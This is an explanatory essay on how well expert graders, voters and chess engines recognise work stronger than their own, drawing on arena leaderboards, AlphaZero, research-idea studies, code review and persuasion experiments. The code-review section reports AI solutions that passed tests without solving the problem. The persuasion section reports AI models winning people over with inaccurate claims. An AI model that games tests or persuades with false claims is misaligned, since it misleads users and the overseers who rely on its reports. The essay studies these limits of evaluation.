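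Zhao and colleagues instead removed most of the formatting before anyone voted. They told the models to write plain text and had another AI model tidy the results. Length still influenced the researchers who voted, but less than it influenced voters on Chatbot Arena (a weight of 0.14 versus 0.25).

Style control can overcorrect. A lease memo may be longer because it covers a risk that the shorter one missed, and adjusting for length would remove some of the credit it deserves for that. Style control also misses features that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. Separating style from substance properly takes an experiment that changes an answer's polish or assertiveness but keeps its content the same.

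### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and tuning for votes

Developers can also learn what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes LMArena for letting companies test several private versions of a model and disclose only the best result. It estimates that choosing the best of ten versions can add about 100 points to a model's score, enough to win 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model.

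Luck would explain a 100-point gain only if each version had very few votes. The best of ten scores drawn from a bell curve is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Random voting error alone would produce that much spread only with around 30 votes per version. With thousands of votes, the gain would have to come from a version that voters preferred. This is harder to correct than luck, because more votes would confirm the high rating.

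The problem had already appeared with Llama 4, when Meta entered an experimental version of the model that differed from the one it released. In an April 2025 statement, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. The statement did not address the paper's wider criticism. Mark Zuckerberg later said on a podcast, which Willison also quotes, that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

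Zhao and colleagues admit only publicly available models to their own arena, which stops companies from choosing among secret entries. Companies can still train a public model on what voters tend to prefer.

### What a vote can show when the voter hasn't done the task

People often ask a model for help because they don't know the answer. The bakery's owner can tell which memo is clearer, which one answers the question, and whether either misstates facts about the shop. But she can't tell whether the notice period is right unless she checks the lease. If she votes for the memo with the wrong period because it is easier to follow, her vote accurately records her preference but not which memo gives the correct legal advice.

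Professionals can check more, but they don't necessarily take the time. MedArena's clinicians took a median of 55 seconds per vote, while GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They didn't know the subject well enough to judge 17 of them, and they considered 9% of the rest wrong.

Some of MedArena's most informative comments came from people who evidently already knew the answer. One clinician rejected both descriptions of a microscope slide, pointing out that one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver. A clinician who needed help with the slide might have missed the error. Questions that voters can already answer produce well-informed votes, but they can't test whether a model's knowledge exceeds the voter's.

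Votes are therefore good evidence of what readers want and which faults they can see, but much weaker evidence of whether advice is correct. In July 2026, Arena tried to add some of the missing information by launching a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. Arena could also ask people to vote again after they have used an answer. The bakery's owner, for example, would be much better able to choose between the two memos once the landlord had replied.

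## Chess, Go and other tests where the right answer is known

In chess and Go, the result of a game shows who played better, whereas a voter in a preference arena may never find out whether the memo she preferred gave the right advice. Both games also have a long record of play far above the human level, which professional work mostly lacks. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and later programs are much stronger. Researchers can therefore test how a weaker judge assesses stronger play, which Manheim only imagined.

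The result of a game reflects the whole game, so it doesn't show whether any single move was good. Databases give exact answers for chess endgames with very few pieces. For other positions, researchers have to rely on a program stronger than the players.

### How a weaker program ranked the world champions

Guid and Bratko's *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* compared 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, many of whom never played each other. It used the chess program Crafty as the judge. Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions.

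In each position, Crafty looked 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), chose the best move and gave it a value in pawns. It also gave a value to the move the champion had played. A champion's score was the average difference:

average error = Σ |value of best move − value of move played| / number of moves.

Guid and Bratko ignored the first 11 moves of each game because modern players know more opening theory. They also left out positions that were already won or lost, where a sensible player may choose a safe move over the best one. That left more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 championship games.

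José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average error, at 0.101 pawns per move. Kramnik was next at 0.106, Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov had 0.128 and 0.129, and Steinitz was last at 0.230. The difference between two opponents' errors, as scored by Crafty, had a correlation of 0.89 with the outcome of their games. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a player who loses has usually made moves that worsened the position, and any competent program can detect that.

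### Stronger programs, shallower searches and quiet players

Readers objected that Crafty, a chess program rated 2620, was too weak to judge Kasparov. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) responded by weakening it further, repeating the ranking of champions at every search depth from 2 to 12 plies. Even at 2 plies, or one move ahead for each side, Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz kept their places relative to the other champions.

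In 2011, by contrast, Guid and Bratko reported in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, ranked those same players in the same order at every search depth. Rybka 3's ranking of all 14 champions was also much like Crafty's. Guid and Bratko concluded that a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the players to rank them sensibly.

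The conclusion holds best for players who were far apart. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, point out that the order of the other champions changed with search depth, so there was no reason to treat the 12-ply order as definitive. They also argue that the method measures how much a player differs from the program, which isn't the same as error.

Style makes this worse, because a player who avoids complications has fewer chances to go wrong, and Capablanca's positions were the simplest of any champion's. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this by estimating how the champions would have done in equally complex positions. They counted a position as complex if Crafty's choice of move kept changing as it searched deeper and the changes mattered. With this correction, Kramnik came first instead.

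Regan and colleagues give a more extreme case, using a cruder measure: the share of a player's moves that match a program's first choice. At a 1979 tournament in Montreal, Karpov finished joint first even though his share, 49.9%, was by far the lowest of the ten players. His games were unusually unclear, and Regan and colleagues' model predicted that even a player of championship standard would match the program only about 51% of the time in those positions.

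The sharpest critic, the computer scientist Søren Riis, found in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006) that the chess engine Crafty marked down a winning rook sacrifice by Bobby Fischer by 0.41 pawns. It marked down a crushing bishop move by Kasparov by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its top 20 moves. A false penalty of two pawns equals the error Kasparov would usually accumulate over about 15 moves.

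Neither move came from a world championship match, so neither affected the rankings. But when Rybka 3 replaced Crafty, Fischer did significantly better and Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov. Crafty may well have undervalued Fischer's and Kasparov's deepest moves, although Kasparov and Karpov were close under either program.

### When a weaker judge's ranking turns upside down

Riis also predicted that Crafty would rank chess programs stronger than itself in roughly reverse order of strength, because the strongest would be the least likely to play like Crafty. Crafty would rank itself first by definition.

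In a reply published alongside Riis's article, Guid and Bratko gave a formula for a simpler version of their method, which counts how often a player's move matches the judge's. If a player finds the best move with probability p, the judge finds it with probability c, and there are n equally tempting wrong moves, the player gets credit with probability

pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) / n.

If each position has one right move and ten wrong ones, and the judge is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get credit for 63%, 57% and 50% of their moves. These scores are too low, but the order is correct. A perfect player would still rank first, with 70%.

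The formula assumes that the player's mistakes and the judge's are independent, which is unrealistic. Some positions are hard for everyone and contain one natural-looking move that is wrong. Suppose the judge finds the best move in 70 positions out of 100. If a player finds it in R of those 70 and in W of the other 30, the expected credit is

R + s(30 − W),

where s is the chance that a player who goes wrong in one of the 30 makes the same mistake as the judge. On yes-or-no questions s is 1, which gives the backward ranking that Dorner and colleagues described. In chess it can be much lower. The players in the table are invented.

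| Player | R | W | Best moves found | Credit if mistakes rarely coincide (s = 0.1) | Credit if they usually coincide (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club player | 50 | 3 | 53 | 53 | 72 |
| Champion | 66 | 9 | 75 | 68 | 83 |
| Strong program | 70 | 18 | 88 | 71 | 80 |
| Perfect player | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The champion scores higher than the club player in both columns. For players stronger than the champion, scores level off if mistakes rarely coincide, but if mistakes usually coincide, scores fall until the perfect player ranks below the club player.

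So Guid and Bratko can be right about champions while Riis is right about programs, though Riis didn't run the test. The champions made many mistakes that Crafty could detect, and those mistakes largely determined the ranking. Expert graders are in the same position as Crafty while the models they grade still leave out files or misread a lease. The ranking becomes unreliable once the models differ mainly on points the graders get wrong.

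### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, to test whether top players can follow ideas beyond their own. The researchers looked for patterns inside the program that explained its choice of plan. They kept those that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then turned positions that illustrated each pattern into puzzles.

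Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, worked on the puzzles in three phases. They first attempted a set unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and predicted continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same patterns. The middle phase has no scores because the grandmasters were studying the answers. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

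| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterward, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the puzzles were exceptionally hard. The low first scores therefore don't mean that world champions usually miss the program's moves.

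The improvement is probably real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests. Performance rose on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per pattern with a standard error of 0.12, but results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3. No comparison group tried the second set without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from practice or learning to expect strange answers.

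One puzzle shows why a better move can be hard to recognize. The grandmaster develops a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then moves it to the grandmaster's square. The detour looks like a waste of time, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

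A grader who saw only the two bishop moves would probably prefer the grandmaster's. A strong player who sees the whole continuation can check each step, and the grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's continuations called its ideas "clever" and "very nice". This supports Christiano's claim that people can verify a good idea they couldn't have found, at least when someone shows them the steps.

However, the grandmasters knew when they praised the moves that they came from a program stronger than any human. A blind choice between their own move and AlphaZero's would have been the closest equivalent of a GDPval comparison, but nobody asked them to make one. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives some reason to doubt that they would always have chosen correctly, because in some puzzles a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move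 and then played a different one.

### How commentators first took move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was commentating in English. According to *What was so great about move 37*, he put the stone for move 37 on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming that the person relaying the moves had made a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, a familiar shape, but farther from the edge than usual. The commentators first suspected a misclick, then didn't understand the move, and then called it a known bad one. Redmond's co-commentator also said he had thought it was a mistake.

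AlphaGo won the game, and opinion of the move changed completely. Redmond later called it creative and unique. Google put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. If the commentators had had to grade the move in the first minute, they would have marked it down for being unfamiliar, though professionals now admire it.

The move was less decisive than it is usually described. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) points out that it didn't win the game by itself, since one expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterward. AlphaGo's own estimate reportedly showed a steady advantage late in the game, and Lee agreed. "There was not a moment in time that I felt that I was leading," he later said, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues*.

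Some of the disagreement arose because professionals tend to use the margin as a guide to who is doing well, while AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, so a move that gave up points to make the win safer could look like a blunder. Lawyers might similarly mark down a short memo that deliberately leaves out weak arguments, because thoroughness is usually a good sign.

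Most moves that look like errors to a professional are errors, so it doesn't follow that graders should give strange work the benefit of the doubt. Even AlphaGo's makers couldn't always tell whether a move was a mistake. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described an early move in the fifth game as one that looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. The commentators on move 37 also had help that a grader of a memo doesn't get, because they saw how the game went on and knew that AlphaGo had won the first game.

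### When weak students marked better work

Kruger and Dunning (1999) found that people who do badly on a test overestimate how well they did. Across four studies, participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. One study also tested whether weak performers could judge other people's work, which is closer to what a grader does.

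Several weeks after a grammar test, 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and 19 who had scored in the top quarter came back to mark other students' tests and then rate their own ability again. The weak students marked less accurately, and they didn't lower their self-ratings after seeing better answers than their own. The strong students raised their self-ratings, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did.

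Later critics have focused on the self-ratings. Economics from the Top Down's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022) argues that the Dunning-Kruger pattern is a statistical artifact. If people guessed their percentile at random, the average guess would be 50 in every group. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overestimate by about 38 points, and the top quarter would underestimate by the same amount.

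According to Scientific American, the bottom quarter on Kruger and Dunning's logic test got 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter got 17, but both groups estimated their own scores at about 14. People's general tendency to rate themselves above average could explain why the guesses were around the 62nd percentile rather than the 50th.

These criticisms don't explain the marking results, because each mark can be checked against an answer key. They also don't explain why the strong students raised their self-ratings. The researchers had selected these students by test score, so random guessing wouldn't be expected to make their second self-ratings higher than their first.

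The marking experiment is limited as evidence about expert graders because it involved only 36 students and because marking a grammar question takes almost the same knowledge as answering it. A student who doesn't know the rule will mark by her own wrong answer, much as Crafty did. The grandmasters, by contrast, saw AlphaZero's continuations and knew they could trust the source. Graders seem to learn more from better work when it comes with reasons they can follow.

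### Which professions give experts enough feedback

Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Chess meets both conditions unusually well. The rules never change, and a bad move often loses material within minutes. Modern players can also check any position with a superhuman program, which gives them feedback based on better play than their own.

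The psychologist James Shanteau reached similar conclusions in 1992. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* summarizes his work as showing that experts do best when a problem can be split into parts, the answer can be checked against standards, and feedback is regular. The paper suggests that medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably include tasks that meet such conditions. The firm behind the paper builds automated judges from expert opinions, and the list looks generous. The paper itself cites Philip Tetlock's finding that expertise tends to break down in long-range political prediction, which is a large part of some intelligence analysts' work.

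How easily work can be checked probably depends more on the task than on the profession. An accountant reconciling a bank balance can split the job into entries and knows the same day whether the totals agree. A programmer finds out quickly whether code runs, but may wait years to learn whether its design was easy to maintain. A nurse adjusting a painkiller sees the effect within hours. A lawyer advising on whether to sue may wait years for a result, and if the parties settle, she never learns what a court would have decided. A management consultant's work is even harder to judge, because a client's profits also depend on competitors and the economy.

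A chess player can put the pieces back and try another move, but even in professions with good feedback, advisers see only what happens after the advice that the client took. If a lawyer persuades a bakery to stay until its lease ends, she can't learn how it would have done if it had left in the spring.

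## Expert grades checked against later outcomes

Researchers can sometimes have experts grade work they have only read, then try the work out. An experiment, a test or people's behavior then shows how good it was, ideally without relying on anyone's opinion. If experts recognize quality, the work they graded highly should do well. Work that does far better than its grade would point to a recognition limit or a familiarity penalty. Work can also do far worse than its grade, as AI research ideas did in two Stanford University studies.

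### Research ideas that experts had only read

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared an AI system's research ideas with those of 49 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, so that one person could carry it out in a few months with little computing power. Each specialist wrote one idea for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the system ranked those to pick the best.

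All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in a single style. In a small trial, experts who tried to pick out the AI's ideas were right half the time, no better than guessing. A panel of 79 researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each, and scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the specialists' ideas 4.84, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. At that gap, a randomly chosen review of an AI idea would give a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a specialist's idea roughly 62% of the time. Reviewers also found the AI's ideas more exciting (5.19 against 4.55) and slightly less feasible (6.34 against 6.61). The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the specialists', were too close to show which ideas were better.

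The comparison may have favored the AI. Of the 49 specialists, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the specialists ranked their idea only in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether both halves put the same ideas near the top and bottom. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66% for reviewers of finished papers at a major AI conference.

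Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). An idea that sounded new could therefore score well even if it was infeasible. Experiments on grant review, by contrast, have found a bias against novel proposals.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. The AI had written 24 of the ideas and specialists 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table gives the average scores for the same ideas before and after the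 experiments.

| Score (1 to 10) | Specialists' ideas, before | Specialists' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the specialists' ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended with lower averages on every measure, but it is less certain that they were worse. None of those final differences is statistically significant when each idea is counted once. Most are significant when each review is counted separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence.

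Chance explains little of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The 24 AI ideas started with unusually high overall scores, averaging 5.4, while the ideas the AI system selected itself averaged 4.8 in the first study. If generous reviewers caused that difference, it would account for about half a point of the two-point fall. The people carrying out AI ideas also worked fewer hours (94 against 113), but reviewers rated their code just as highly and thought they had followed the original idea just as closely.

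Changes of plan also explain little of the result. Six AI ideas were supposed to have people, such as native speakers of several languages, judge a model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save money. One reviewer had named the native speakers as a possible major contribution. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the result.

The most likely explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method works. One reviewer wrote that the success of an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that it would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, reviewers could see, for example, that an elaborate method for making a chatbot more empathetic was hardly better than a simple prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

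The second scores are still opinions, even though the reviewers had seen experimental results, so they are weaker evidence than the result of a chess game. But reviewers favored the AI's ideas only when they lacked those results. The first scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. Among the AI's ideas, those that reviewers found most exciting at first tended to excite them less than the others afterward.

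These graders overrated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas, which were no better than the specialists'. Because the graders had no superior work to recognize, the studies are not evidence that experts fail to recognize it. Current models are far stronger and might produce the opposite result. The studies do show that experts can give high scores to work that sounds better than it is, particularly when it is a plan. Business strategies and investment recommendations have the same problem, since their readers have to guess how events will turn out. The problem is much smaller for a finished spreadsheet. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) follows up on this work by comparing the mix of ideas that people and models produce, but it doesn't test whether the ideas succeed.

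### Software maintainers and code that passes its tests

Programmers can check code quickly by running tests on it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, passes a model's solution if the project's tests succeed. In a 2026 study, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI solutions and judged whether they would accept each one. The solutions came from five models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each solution.

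The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code, all of which had been approved before, which suggests how noisy their decisions were. A model whose code was exactly as good would be expected to score 68%, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, turning 34% into 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

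Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good code that maintainers reject but not for bad code that they accept. If a share q of a model's solutions is good, and maintainers accept good code at rate g and bad code at rate b, the share they accept is

qg + (1 − q)b.

If maintainers accept 68% of good solutions and no bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that half the solutions are good. If they also accept 10% of bad solutions, only 41% are good. The study included no deliberately bad code from which to estimate how often maintainers accept bad solutions. The 68% is based on only 47 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, and the researchers' margins of error don't account for this uncertainty.

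Not all of the 32% is random error. The maintainers were reviewing old problems without some of their usual automated checks, and a project's standards may have changed since. They also tended to reject human code over small matters, rating the average human solution as 90% of the way to acceptable. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a looser standard, which about 85% of the human solutions met, the models fell short by about as much as before. Noise therefore can't explain why maintainers rejected so much of the AI code.

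The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some AI solutions passed the tests without solving the problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. The tests missed these real faults, but another programmer can confirm them by running the code. Other rejections concerned quality, such as needless length or ignoring the project's conventions. Some of these problems will make the code harder to maintain, but others may only reflect one maintainer's taste. A larger share of the rejections concerned quality for Claude 4.5 Sonnet than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the most serious faults became rarer.

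Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a valid solution that works differently may fail. This seems to have been uncommon here. The maintainers also reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed solution for only one of those problems.

In this case the experts were more demanding than the automatic tests, often for good reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could pass the tests about half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but it could satisfy the maintainers half the time only on tasks that take about eight minutes. Both figures are rough. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the code after a maintainer's comments.

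### Choosing experiments better than the experts

Some outcomes can show performance above the experts' level without a grader. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model describes an experiment, and a separate AI system writes the code, runs it and reports the result. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one powerful chip or 120 hours have passed. The final score comes from data that the person or model choosing the experiments never sees.

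Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

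compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time.

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

The measure can keep rising after models pass the experts, because for most of the problems the best possible score is a theoretical limit of the data, far beyond what the experts reached. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result back into expert units. Replacing the experts as the reference works here, unlike in GDPval, because nobody has to judge which of two sets of experiments is better.

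An expert reading the models' plans might not have predicted the results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and often bundled several training runs into one. A careful methodologist would probably mark it down for both habits. Yet its estimated multiplier was about 1.7, though the uncertainty is wide enough that it may have been less efficient than the experts. The main text of the paper reports no expert ratings of the experiments, so this possible mismatch between ratings and results is a guess. The researchers could test it by having other experts rate the plans before seeing how each attempt scored.

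A benchmark with a similar name, TASTE, does use expert opinion. Anthropic built it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model scores a point when it prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Other researchers match those preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5. So models trail experts when scored against expert preferences, although the best model beats experts when both are scored by test results. Choosing between proposals and designing experiments are different tasks, which could explain the contrast. But TASTE also couldn't show that a model had better judgment than the researchers, because it scores models on how often they agree with them.

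### Persuasion measured by opinions and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used people's behavior as the outcome. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The persuaders' effect was the change in agreement compared with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

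The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the proposals and had spent about eight paid hours preparing, and they moved opinion by 8.3 points. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved it by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved it by about 13. No individual in the debating studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

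In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

The main results don't include expert debaters' or canvassers' ratings of the conversations. The people the AI and the canvassers talked to did rate their partners, and their ratings agreed with the outcome. They thought the AI made stronger arguments, taught them more and showed more empathy than the canvassers did.

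In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters reread their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect then rose by only one point, which could be chance. They may have understood what made the AI persuasive without being able to copy it. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

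An earlier experiment, *This House Debates AI*, set Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates, and five independent raters judged each one. The model won 51.2% of the time, a much smaller advantage than the newer models had in changing opinions. But the model was older and the debate format was different, so the contrast isn't evidence that raters undervalued its arguments.

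Changing someone's opinion also doesn't show that the advice was good. The AI's advantage came largely from making more factual claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often that partner's claims were wrong. A lease memo could likewise persuade the bakery's owner while getting the law wrong.

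The result also depends on when researchers measure it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

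### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, a proof can make a reader's approval unnecessary. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies and runs in every mobile phone and MRI scanner, takes on the order of N log N steps for N samples. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a faster method was possible. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved on November 24, 2026 that the minimum is about N√(log N) steps. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors.

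The proof applies to a standard model of computation called a linear circuit, in which each step multiplies two available values by fixed numbers and adds the results. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. According to Maier, an outsider has rebuilt the formal proof and checked it again. An expert therefore can't mark the proof down because the argument seems strange. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement describes the right problem, but reading the statement is far easier than following the proof.

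Lean can establish that a result is true, but not that it is useful. OpenAI had published a first, much smaller improvement in October, which Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, described as faster in a "VERY theoretical sense". Engineers would have to decide whether any of these methods could ever save time on a real device. Many results also have no Lean version, so mathematicians still have to check them by reading them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of the October results, marks the ones that have a Lean version.

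People can miss what is important about a proof even after it has been checked. On the same day as the Fourier result, OpenAI published a proof about how fast computers can multiply grids of numbers. Along the way, its model also solved a problem, open since the 1970s, about how hard it is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI noticed and that two outside mathematicians pointed it out. An expert grading the paper for significance could have judged its correctness accurately and still missed one of its most important results.

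### Why most professional work has no such check

The result of legal or business advice depends partly on luck and other people, whereas the correctness of a proof or a model's score on hidden data depends almost entirely on the work itself. A bakery might follow an excellent memo in a dispute with its landlord and still lose because the judge is unsympathetic. Suppose that clients succeed 70% of the time with a good lawyer's advice and 75% of the time with a better model's. A study would need about 1,250 cases with each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few law firms handle that many similar disputes, whereas an expert grader can read two memos in an afternoon.

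Outcomes also can't show that advice was right if nobody follows it, as with the treatment that doctors reject in Manheim's example. In medicine, a direct test would first record physicians' ratings of an AI's advice, then randomly assign patients to treatment with or without the advice, regardless of the ratings. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to allow this for advice that physicians considered harmful, even though a familiarity penalty would do the most damage in those cases.

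The lack of a clear outcome probably affects the work as well as the grading. In the main version of *TasteVal*, people and models could see how well each attempt scored on practice data. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance because there were so few problems, and the experts in the comparison had still seen their scores. But if the drop is real, a model that surpasses experts when it can measure its progress may not surpass them on work like the lease memo.

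Results often arrive too late to help anyone choose a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's research ideas received their final scores about a year after the model came out, when newer models had replaced it.

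## Experiments on novelty, AI labels and polish

Experiments can show what sways a grader even when nobody can wait for an outcome. A property lawyer might mark down a sound lease memo because its approach is new to her (the familiarity penalty) or because she thinks an AI wrote it. She might also mark up a poor memo because it looks polished and is confidently worded. These errors need different remedies. Hiding the author's identity should reduce prejudice against AI, but it does nothing about the effect of an unfamiliar approach or an attractive layout.

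### How medical researchers scored novel proposals

A US medical school invited ideas for research on hormone-related disease and received 150 short proposals. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 of the school's researchers each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

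The study measured unfamiliarity in two ways, both using the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. Distance is how little a proposal's keywords overlap with those of the evaluator's publications. Novelty is the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of some 21 million medical articles.

Evaluators gave higher scores to proposals that were further from their own work. The most distant evaluators scored about one point above the closest, and the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences between the proposals can't explain this. It is also the opposite of what we would expect if evaluators simply marked down unfamiliar work. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults, but nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so the specialists may have been too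 harsh.

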